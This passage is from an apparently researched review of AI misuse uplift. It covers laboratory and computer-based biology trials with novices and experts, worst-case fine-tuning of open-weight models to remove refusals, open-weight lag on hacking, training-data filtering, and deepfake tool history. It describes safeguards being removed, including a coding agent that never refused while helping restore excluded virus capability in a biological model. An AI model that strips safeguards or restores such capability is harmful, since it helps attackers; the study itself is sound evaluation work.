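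Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. People in the LLM group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but they rated the models as less helpful in the eighth week than in the second. Over the same period, people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Heavy users of the models did no better on the first core task than light users.

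The popularity of YouTube suggests that public tutorials already supplied much of the know-how that novices could use. The trial can't show how much, because everyone had access to the videos.

### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

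| Forecasters | Predicted, internet only | Predicted, with LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, mainly because they thought the work would be much easier for beginners than it was. There were only 17 virologists, so the ranking of the groups is somewhat uncertain, but all three groups overestimated how much the models would help.

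The results only slightly lowered forecasters' median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the LLM group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate was 0.7%. Parry and colleagues thus found that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the forecast risk, presumably because a would-be attacker faces many other obstacles.

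Two smaller laboratory trials came before this one. In a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a standard task, five with an AI reasoning model and five with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better, but *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes the trial as underpowered (too small to detect a realistic effect reliably). With five people in a group, one person's result changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. Anthropic's 2025 laboratory trial with eight people found no evidence of uplift.

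### Much larger gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) was published the same month as Hong and colleagues' trial. It reported that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The tasks were "in silico", meaning done on a computer, and involved no laboratory work.

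The 57 participants worked on eight sets of questions and problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered multiple-choice and written questions, alternating between tasks with LLMs and tasks without them, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on the longer coding problems, each either with LLMs or without.

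Four of the question sets also had scores from experts who had used the internet but no LLMs. Novices with LLMs, who had no training in the subject, outscored the experts on three of the four. The comparison slightly favors the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, points out that novices' accuracy was only about 5% without LLMs and 17% with them, so even those with LLMs got most questions wrong. This is a fair objection to the headline number, although some of these questions are too hard for most experts too. The commentary also notes that the results were noisiest on the task most directly concerned with dual-use work, which has both peaceful and harmful applications.

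The design also has some weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues could log LLM use only on their own platform, so they couldn't rule out that people in the control condition used an LLM elsewhere. A few participants found some of the questions online. On one long problem, everyone received the key scientific paper, which probably reduced how much the models could help. Most of these weaknesses would make the measured uplift too small, so they are no reason to doubt that the gain was large.

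The LLMs often scored higher alone than the novices using them, which complicates the idea of uplift. Where this happened, a novice could do well by copying the model's answer and sometimes did worse by departing from it.

### Why the laboratory results are so different

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the interval for the laboratory trial ends at 2.62 and the interval for the computer study begins at 2.63. Part of the gap arises because a higher baseline success rate leaves less room for improvement. When 5% of answers are right without help, the success rate can rise at most twentyfold. On the first core task in the laboratory, 55% of the internet group succeeded, so a perfect assistant could have multiplied the success rate by no more than 1.8.

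The tasks also differ in how much a model can do for its user. A model can do all the work of answering a question, but in a laboratory the novice has to carry out the answer by hand, look at the result and judge whether it is normal. A novice who doesn't know what a normal result looks like may not realise there is something to ask about.

Biologists call the missing ability tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill. How much protection it offers is disputed. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the term covers abilities that people learn at very different speeds. In their view, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They think biosecurity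 professionals rely too heavily on basic techniques as a barrier. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and thousands of students, some still at school, enter an international bioengineering competition every year.

These numbers are evidence that many people can learn, but most of those people had teachers, and they chose the subject. The laboratory trial is a better test because its participants worked alone, and its results support both sides. Experts had expected the first core task to depend heavily on hands-on skill, but more than half of the internet group completed it without a teacher. On each of the other two core tasks, at most 18% of either group succeeded. The need for basic skill therefore looks like a weak barrier, while a long sequence of tasks remained a strong one for beginners with eight weeks.

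Participants struggled with more than hands-on skill. Researchers from RAND, a policy research organisation, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, went back to the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), concentrates on the second core task, the only one on which the LLM group did worse. Before starting bench work, participants had to make some choices that required only a computer.

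By the new count, 31 of the 60 people in the LLM group who got this far made their last attempt with a plan that couldn't have worked. Another 17 had a workable plan but failed anyway, and 12 succeeded in the laboratory. The original data had counted 56 of the 60 as choosing correctly, so lack of practice seemed to explain most of the failures. But many of the 56 had requested several options at once, and the notebooks showed that they often went on to use a wrong one.

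Success among people with a workable plan was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' frequent bad advice partly explains the low uplift. The people who chose correctly may also have been more able, in which case fewer than 41% of the others would have succeeded with better advice. Even so, this is good evidence that the trial measured the limits of the models as well as the limits of beginners' practical skills.

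The trial found no significant difference, but its statistical power was so low that it could easily have missed a real effect. Low power doesn't explain why the models' estimated effect was small, however. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The internet group's actual rate was much lower, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

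The two studies used much the same models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the models' age doesn't explain the gap between the results, but it does limit what either study shows about the present. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts, and respond better to badly written prompts. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data, and GPT-6 Astra did better on it than its predecessor. These tasks are closer to what a struggling novice needs help with than a virology quiz is, though OpenAI also lists areas where its models still fall short.

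After seeing the results, forecasters expected only slow change, predicting that 7% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts deserve little weight, because the same people predicted the first trial badly and AI progress has often been faster than forecast since then.

Only new trials can settle this, and they are slow. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a post by its co-author Luca Righetti for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti would like such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each model in between. He adds that this only works for releases a developer can at least partly reverse, which rules out open weights.

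More laboratory evidence should arrive eventually, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published in November, mentions laboratory trials in their early stages. For Beam's release, the company ran a small trial on paper, in which novices had five hours to write a plan with the help of either Beam or Kimi K3, another open-weight model. No group used the internet alone, so the trial could not measure how much either model adds to it.

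### Trials with trained scientists

The first trials of this kind, in 2024, mostly found no clear effect. RAND had 15 teams plan a hypothetical biological attack, with or without an LLM, and found no significant difference in the quality of the plans (P = 0.64). OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists and 50 students. The biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. An Anthropic trial with 30 experts had a similar outcome. The models in all three trials are now obsolete, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

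Since then, most evidence about trained people has come from system cards, in which developers describe a new model and their tests of it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a demanding virology task. Twelve of them used the model without its safeguards, ten used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders scored each protocol and checked it for 18 critical failures, each of which would have ruined the procedure.

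The group with Mythos Preview earned 64% of the points on average and the internet group earned 37%, a statistically significant difference. But the protocols written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, and the best one contained two. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. Nobody produced a protocol that would have worked, and Anthropic stressed that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

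Small groups make the finer comparisons unreliable. Biologists with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 in an earlier trial with the older Opus 4.5. The newer model was probably not worse. Participants in the earlier trial had four days to fit in their 16 hours, while those in the later trial had three, and with ten people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance. In five runs without a human participant, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern among novices.

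In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 by giving seven chemists with PhDs access to the model and three others only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift over the internet group, with most ratings at a moderate level. In a separate exercise, five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled LLM user, developed plans for a catastrophic attack. They said the model had helped moderately to greatly with most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. These teams had no comparison group, so their ratings measure only how useful they found the model.

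Anthropic also used a peaceful task to test whether the model could replace specialist knowledge. Six biologists, each paired with an LLM expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outscored all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken an average of 72.5 working days.

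Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a repeat with five teams, and this time the two specialist teams did slightly better. The graders couldn't reliably tell whose work was whose, and the strongest team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With only two or three teams on each side, the order could easily change again. In both exercises, the gap between generalists and specialists was small when both had the model. Neither exercise included a team without the model, so they don't show how large the gap would have been without it.

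The September card relies on experts' ratings of the model, with no comparison group that had only the internet. The scale runs from 0 to 4, where 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means that it offers insights few people in the world could provide. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists gave it a 3, and a third gave it a 0. Nobody gave it a 4. A scale like this can track progress from one model to the next, but a rating of 2 doesn't translate into any particular success rate.

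Anthropic's conclusions go further than the trials alone would justify, and the company is open about its uncertainty. It treats its recent models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training, though it says it can't tell with full confidence whether they are. Anthropic says that Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, could provide a malicious user with "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". That is a claim about marginal uplift, and none of these trials tested it beyond written work. It is still a defensible reason for strong safeguards, since waiting for laboratory proof could be a serious mistake.

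### Whether novices are the right people to study

Some critics think that trials with novices study the wrong people. A skilled person needs less help to become dangerous, so as models improve, skilled people should reach that point first. A trial with novices would give a warning only after the danger had arrived. These critics consider it irrelevant that 95% of novices failed to finish three tasks, because the people they worry about already learned to do those tasks in graduate school.

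Supporters of novice trials reply that novices far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose the ratio is 1,000 to 1, and the same share of each group wants to do harm. A model that helps one more novice in 10,000 succeed would then add as many successes as a model that raises the trained group's success rate by ten percentage points. A trial with 153 people, or even 15,000, would not detect such a small uplift among novices.

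The calculation holds only if novices can complete the whole project, which no trial has shown. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and their participants practised separate tasks without combining them into one project. If novices are almost certain to fail at some other stage, a higher success rate at the bench makes no difference, however many novices there are. Skilled people are also likely to do more damage per success. The critics therefore have the stronger argument about the worst outcomes, although it weakens as beginners become able to do more.

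The evidence is mixed on whether beginners or experts gain more from a model. Experts who tested Mythos Preview often said that it helped most in the areas the user knew least about. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 two months later suggested that users with more expertise got more out of the model. Both can be true if beginners gain more relative to where they started, while experts end up further ahead. One of the experts also suggested that a model may only seem more helpful outside a user's own field, because people find it hard to notice its mistakes there.

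The September card supports his view. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while the others carried the errors into their plans. Some of Anthropic's science fellows tried the exercise and found they needed their subject knowledge to ask useful questions. Graders rated their plans only marginally feasible.

People with some university biology, who fall between beginners and specialists, may matter more than either group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, suggests that they could gain more from AI than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Universities produce hundreds of thousands of them, so they also matter, as beginners do, because they are numerous. There is little direct evidence on how much they benefit. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience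 changed the benefit from LLMs, but they could check this on only one task, and all their participants had very little laboratory experience.

A trial with experienced people in a real laboratory would help most, but nobody appears to have published one. Righetti thinks such trials are feasible but much harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define in original research than in a standard task. Work closer to a real weapon also needs stricter oversight.

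## Tests of released weights and the software around them

The biology trials measured how much a chatbot helps people beyond what the internet already offers. Before publishing weights, a developer has to find out something narrower, which is how much they would add to the open-weight models people already have, because it can't recall the files afterwards. Some developers give themselves more time by limiting access at first. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai initially gave GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

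The developer has to estimate what the model could do after somebody has modified it. Testing the model as released largely measures how often it refuses, and people who hold the weights can train a copy that doesn't refuse.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI made such an estimate before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested them. OpenAI never released these copies. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

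OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the company wanted to answer. One was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, a level in OpenAI's safety policy that, in biology, means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The other was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology, and a model can pass either test while failing the other.

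For comparison, Wallace and colleagues used three Chinese open-weight models and OpenAI's hosted model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. The biology results below are for the copy trained to do as well as possible.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
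| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Average of four outside tests by SecureBio | About the same | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser |

The modified copy was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, mostly by small margins. It scored higher than the human experts on long written answers, but fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols, even after extra training aimed at that skill. The version that OpenAI planned to release scored zero on the long answers because it refused every question, so testing only that version would have revealed almost nothing about the modified copy.

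Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open-weight models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so their comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. When they compared the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser, on most tests some other open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well.

No version of gpt-oss did better than o3 at hacking. Extra training improved its results on professional-level competition puzzles by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues blame general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon, more than a lack of hacking knowledge.

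People who run a model themselves can also let it try as often as they like. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching a program for flaws on a private computer might accept that many, but hundreds of failed attempts on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified copies didn't reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a little to the biological capabilities people already had, but not significantly advance them. These findings "contributed to" the decision to release, according to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*.

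Using o3 as the upper comparison made this easier to accept. OpenAI was already treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so a modified gpt-oss that roughly matched o3 was perhaps one step below the level at which the company required stronger safeguards. Wallace and colleagues warned of the boiling frog problem, in which small increases in risk add up unnoticed, and thought that even small open-weight models might one day reach High.

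### No human users took part

OpenAI defines High by what a novice can do with a model's help, but the study measured what the model could do by itself. Human experts supplied some of the comparison scores, but nobody in the study tried to carry out a task with gpt-oss.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with language models often scored lower than the models did alone, so a model's high score may overstate the uplift it gives people. A low score may understate it, because a model that fails a simulated attack by wasting time or stopping early could still be useful to a person who keeps it on track. The 0% scores are good evidence that gpt-oss couldn't carry out such an attack unaided in 2025, but much weaker evidence of what a skilled hacker could do with it.

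For biology, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues partly fills the gap. People with o3 and similar models were no more likely to complete all three core tasks than people with only the internet. If a modified gpt-oss was about as good as o3, it would probably have helped beginners in that laboratory little more than o3 did. This inference doesn't extend to trained biologists or to the much stronger open-weight models of late 2026.

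The tests also give evidence about only one factor in expected harm, the success rate. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models with equal scores may differ in how easy they are to run or how often they make things up. Most of their biology questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and their hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

Testing cannot rule out an ability that the testers failed to bring out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. OpenAI's approach reduces this problem because few attackers could train a model better than the company that built it.

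### An early study with human users

The first study of released weights, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), recruited 17 people, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in biology. The participants pretended to be terrorists who wanted to obtain a historical pandemic virus, and did not hide that aim. Each used two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 side by side, one with its safeguards and one without, and could also search the web.

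The version with safeguards refused almost every openly malicious request, while the version without them almost always tried to answer. All but one of the participants found the version without safeguards much more helpful. After one to three hours, no participant had enough information to obtain the virus, although one came very close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, no matter how good the original safeguards were.

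The study can't support so strong a conclusion, because no group worked with the internet alone. Some participants may have learned nothing from Llama 2 that they couldn't have found by searching online. Kapoor and colleagues later marked this paper on biological weapons as incomplete because it lacked that comparison. The study instead measured how much information the safeguards block when users say they are terrorists, and real attackers would presumably lie.

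Llama 2 is long obsolete, so the paper is mainly of historical interest, but one of its minor results still fits the later evidence. Gopal and colleagues trained the unguarded version further on virology papers, and this didn't noticeably improve it. In OpenAI's study, too, most of the improvement in biology came from the model no longer refusing and from its use of a web browser. Both results suggest that specialised training may add less than expected to a model that already answers every question.

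### How far open weights lag behind

If the leading developers keep their best weights private, anyone who wants an equally capable model without safeguards has to wait until somebody publishes one. Researchers estimate the wait by taking an open-weight model's test score and checking how much earlier a closed model first did as well.

For hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research group Epoch AI have published estimates, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). For general ability, there is a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI and a December one by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

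| Date of estimate | Type of test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | General index | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| October 2026 | Index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

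The figures differ partly because open-weight models lag further in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI found a longer lag on its hacking index than on its general one, although it took the two measurements five months apart. Kimi K3, an earlier model from the same Chinese company as Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows the same pattern. Raschka put it 95 days behind on general ability when its weights came out, but British and American government testers found it far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

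Task length matters too. AISI's short tasks each test a specific skill. Its main simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, so a model has to plan and keep going. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long task. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has fewer of them.

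On some tests, open-weight models don't lag behind closed ones. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark for finding known security flaws, though it came behind both on a test of exploiting such flaws. Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are 4–6 months behind on public ones and 8–10 months behind on private ones. This may be because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

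The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model had come out in those 29 days. An estimate made on release day will usually show the smallest lag.

AISI had measured a lag of 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed by July 2026. But when closed models improve quickly, even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models from April 2026, and it wouldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest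 closed US models.

There is less evidence on the lag in biology. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind two leading closed models on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relied on another outlet's report. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks.

### What one developer gains by withholding

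These lags are roughly how long the leading closed developers together delay access to open-weight models of similar ability by keeping their weights private. A single developer may cause a much shorter delay. Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo, which scored 323 on Raschka's index, on 1 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with a score of 337, had already been available for nearly a month, so keeping Ergo private would not have delayed access to an open-weight model of that general ability.

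Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, was the best open-weight model, so keeping it private would have delayed access until somebody else published one as good. The length of that delay depends on Kimi's nearest open-weight competitor, and Kimi's lag behind the closed models doesn't measure it. The delay could also differ by subject, since Ergo might be better than Kimi at something that the general index barely tests.

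AISI describes the lag as a short window in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to prepare. Public release dates may understate that window, because companies can have a capable model for some time before they sell access to it. Defenders benefit from the extra time only if the company gives them early access, as Anthropic did with the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview.

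### Whether the largest models favour rich attackers

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* predicts that misuse of the largest open-weight models will be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, develops such models and has an interest in this reassuring conclusion, but the models do require expensive hardware.

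The claim is weaker for people who only want to use a model. Fine-tuning takes expertise but only has to be done once, and according to the framework itself, a single altered copy can reach many users. Running costs can also be low when another company supplies the hardware. AISI estimates that one very long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for the closed models. But the company supplying the hardware can monitor these customers, as any host can.

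Hardware is also a temporary barrier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year. Rich attackers therefore probably do have an advantage in running the very largest models privately, but any particular ability is likely to reach ordinary computers soon afterwards.

### Leaving know-how out of the weights

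A developer can also try to publish weights that contain less of the dangerous information a tutorial would provide, by filtering material on subjects such as biological weapons out of the training data. If a user then removes the model's refusals, the model still lacks the information to answer.

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering training data as one of the more promising safeguards for open-weight models. Fine-tuning can quickly reverse most attempts to make a finished model forget something, but some evidence suggests that filtering holds up better. It seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapon development, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. This may be because a complex ability depends on many pieces of knowledge, while a model can pick up offensive language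 almost anywhere.

OpenAI's own results were less encouraging. The company had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it took from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't halved. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology when neither model refused, but it didn't. This is a weak test of filtering as a whole, because half the data may be enough to learn from and the models may have differed in other ways. It does show that a developer can reduce the data substantially without a measurable loss of ability.

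Filtering has other limits. Training datasets are so large that a developer can't be sure of finding everything dangerous in them. Some knowledge is also too valuable to leave out. For example, a model that never learned programming would be useless for hacking, but it would also be useless to most paying customers. And a model with a web browser can look up what it never learned. Browsing accounted for much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology, so a common tool can evidently replace some of the know-how that filtering removes.

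### Coding agents and biological software

Some of the most specialised know-how in biology is built into biological AI models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text. These models can help experts design new molecules, but people used to need training in computational biology to use them. The chatbot trials did not include these models.

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a 2026 analysis by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the research organisation GovAI, cites evidence that coding agents, which write and run programs for their users, can now operate biological models. People once expected chatbots to help beginners with basic work and biological models to help experts with advanced work. But an agent that runs the biological model for its user gives less experienced people access to the software, and lets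 experts test many more designs than they could by hand.

Righetti and colleagues also tested whether an agent could help someone change such a model. The developers of one open-weight biological model had excluded data on certain dangerous viruses from its training. Lukosiute, who had no background in biology, used Anthropic's agent Claude Code to try to restore some of the missing ability. She finished within a weekend for about $760, and the agent never refused. Black, an expert, had needed several weeks to do the same job without an agent.

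The improvement was smaller than this comparison suggests. The researchers measured how badly the model predicted virus sequences, so lower scores are better. On sequences it had trained on, the score fell from 3.61 to 2.44. On sequences it hadn't seen, which are a better test of general ability, it fell only from 3.60 to 3.09, and this drop could have been due to chance (P = 0.10). Making anything dangerous would also take much more than predicting sequences. The researchers published the result because other public models were already better at such tasks.

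The experiment also doesn't show how much of the time saved was due to the agent. It had one participant and no control group. Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer, so she was a beginner in biology but not in machine learning. She could also draw on another team's published code, which hadn't been available to Black. Righetti and colleagues acknowledge all this, but they think the agent almost certainly made the job meaningfully easier because it did most of the hard parts itself. That is a reasonable reading, and it counts against relying on filtering alone to safeguard an open-weight biological model.

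Agents might also help people build harmful biological models from scratch. Three graduate students built an open-source equivalent of a leading protein model in four months, so the programming is already manageable for a small team. Good data may be much harder to get. Righetti and colleagues estimate that the computing to train AlphaFold 2, a protein model, cost about $1 million in 2021 and might now cost as little as $50,000. The public database of protein structures it was trained on took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion. If data is the main obstacle, better agents will make less difference. The researchers are unsure whether it is, and expect the answer to vary between biological problems.

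The finding means that safeguards on biological models that were adequate when only specialists could undo them may become inadequate as general-purpose agents improve. More than 100 researchers have endorsed safety tests before biological models are released, but Righetti and colleagues report that developers carried them out for fewer than 2.5% of releases.

### The same model with different software

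The cleanest way to measure what a tool adds is to keep the model the same and change only the software around it. In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues did something close to this with software that had gpt-oss suggest several next steps in a hacking exercise and choose the best. The model's scores rose by at most four percentage points.

A browser made little difference in hacking either. Even after training with one, gpt-oss didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts, and it found helpful information in only 4%. But in biology, the browser was one of the two main sources of improvement. The value of the same software can therefore vary widely between tasks, which is a reason to distrust any general figure for how much tools help.

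Better software could probably have added more to hacking ability than these small gains. Wallace and colleagues used simple programs, and they cite earlier studies in which more elaborate ones, such as software that divides a job among several agents, improved results. The consulting firm Booz Allen goes further in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), claiming that testing a model in isolation "materially understates the risk" and that evaluators should assess the whole system of model, software and autonomy. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has a motive to stress the danger, but its point about software is plausible.

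These tests concern software that makes a model more capable. An abuse app mainly brings in more users, which a benchmark score can't measure. To find out how much such an app helps beginners, researchers would have to give them the same weights with and without a finished app and compare how many succeed. Nobody appears to have published such a trial for biology or hacking.

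## Which layer people use to make deepfake abuse

Researchers have run something close to such a trial using harmless deepfakes. Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023), in *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, asked 39 people at a university to make a video in which a member of the research team appeared to speak a sentence he had never said. Participants had two hours and could use anything they found online. Nine succeeded (23.1%). The researchers then invited everyone back to repeat the task with named tools and public tutorials for using them. Of the 29 who returned, 17 succeeded (58.6%).

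Part of the rise may be due to practice, because everyone had already tried once. The ten missing people matter less, because the success rate would still have been 44% if all of them had come back and failed. But the trial added tools and tutorials together, so it can't separate their effects. In a pilot with four people, the biggest difficulty was finding the right tool, and the next biggest was getting it to work. Knowing which tool to use is know-how, so the pilot hints that a tutorial may help a lot even when the software is free.

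Few people would choose that software today. Since 2017, people have made sexual deepfakes with four main kinds of technology. Each let people make them who couldn't before, and the older kinds haven't disappeared.

| Technology | Period | What changed | Who could newly take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swap programs | From 2017 | Free tools, and forums that taught people to use them | Technically able people with time and many images of the target |
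| Nudification apps | From 2019, on a large scale by 2023 | Easier tools | Anyone with a photo and a little money |
| Open-weight image models and their variants | From 2022 | Weights | Hobbyists who could install software and download a variant that someone else had made |
| General chatbots | On a large scale from late 2025 | Hosted access | Anyone with an account, without looking for an abuse site |

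### Face-swap programs and the forums that taught them

In December 2017, Reddit users made dozens of fake nude images of famous women with a face-swap program. The users' forum had over 90,000 subscribers, according to Ding and colleagues, and most of them presumably came to view images rather than make them. Reddit banned the forum two months later, and many members moved to MrDeepFakes, a site that combined a video library, a marketplace and a discussion forum until it closed in May 2025.

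The programs were free, but using them took a lot of skill and many images of the target. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* reports that the creators of the most popular program also built MrDeepFakes, to encourage people to use their code. The program's page sent users to the site for technical support. The creators evidently thought the program would not spread far unless somebody taught people to use it.

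Timmerman and colleagues studied deepfake communities in 2023. Ding and colleagues cite research on MrDeepFakes that found forum sections for technical help with the programs and the images needed to train them. People who didn't want to learn could pay for custom videos. Han, Li and colleagues (2025) examined this trade, and how makers got what they needed, in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*. The site's rules allowed only well-established celebrities as targets, but Han and colleagues found little enforcement.

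According to Cui and colleagues' summary of both studies, the software of the time was so demanding that only a few skilled people could make such videos. The tutorials helped people who were already fairly capable, while everyone else watched or bought videos that others had made.

### Open-weight models and variants of real people

The release of a photorealistic image generator's weights in August 2022 let anyone with the skill fine-tune the model on photos of a particular person and share the variant. To use it, other people only had to install some software and download the file.

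*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the best-known count of these variants. That count is two separate counts, which the headline figures mix.

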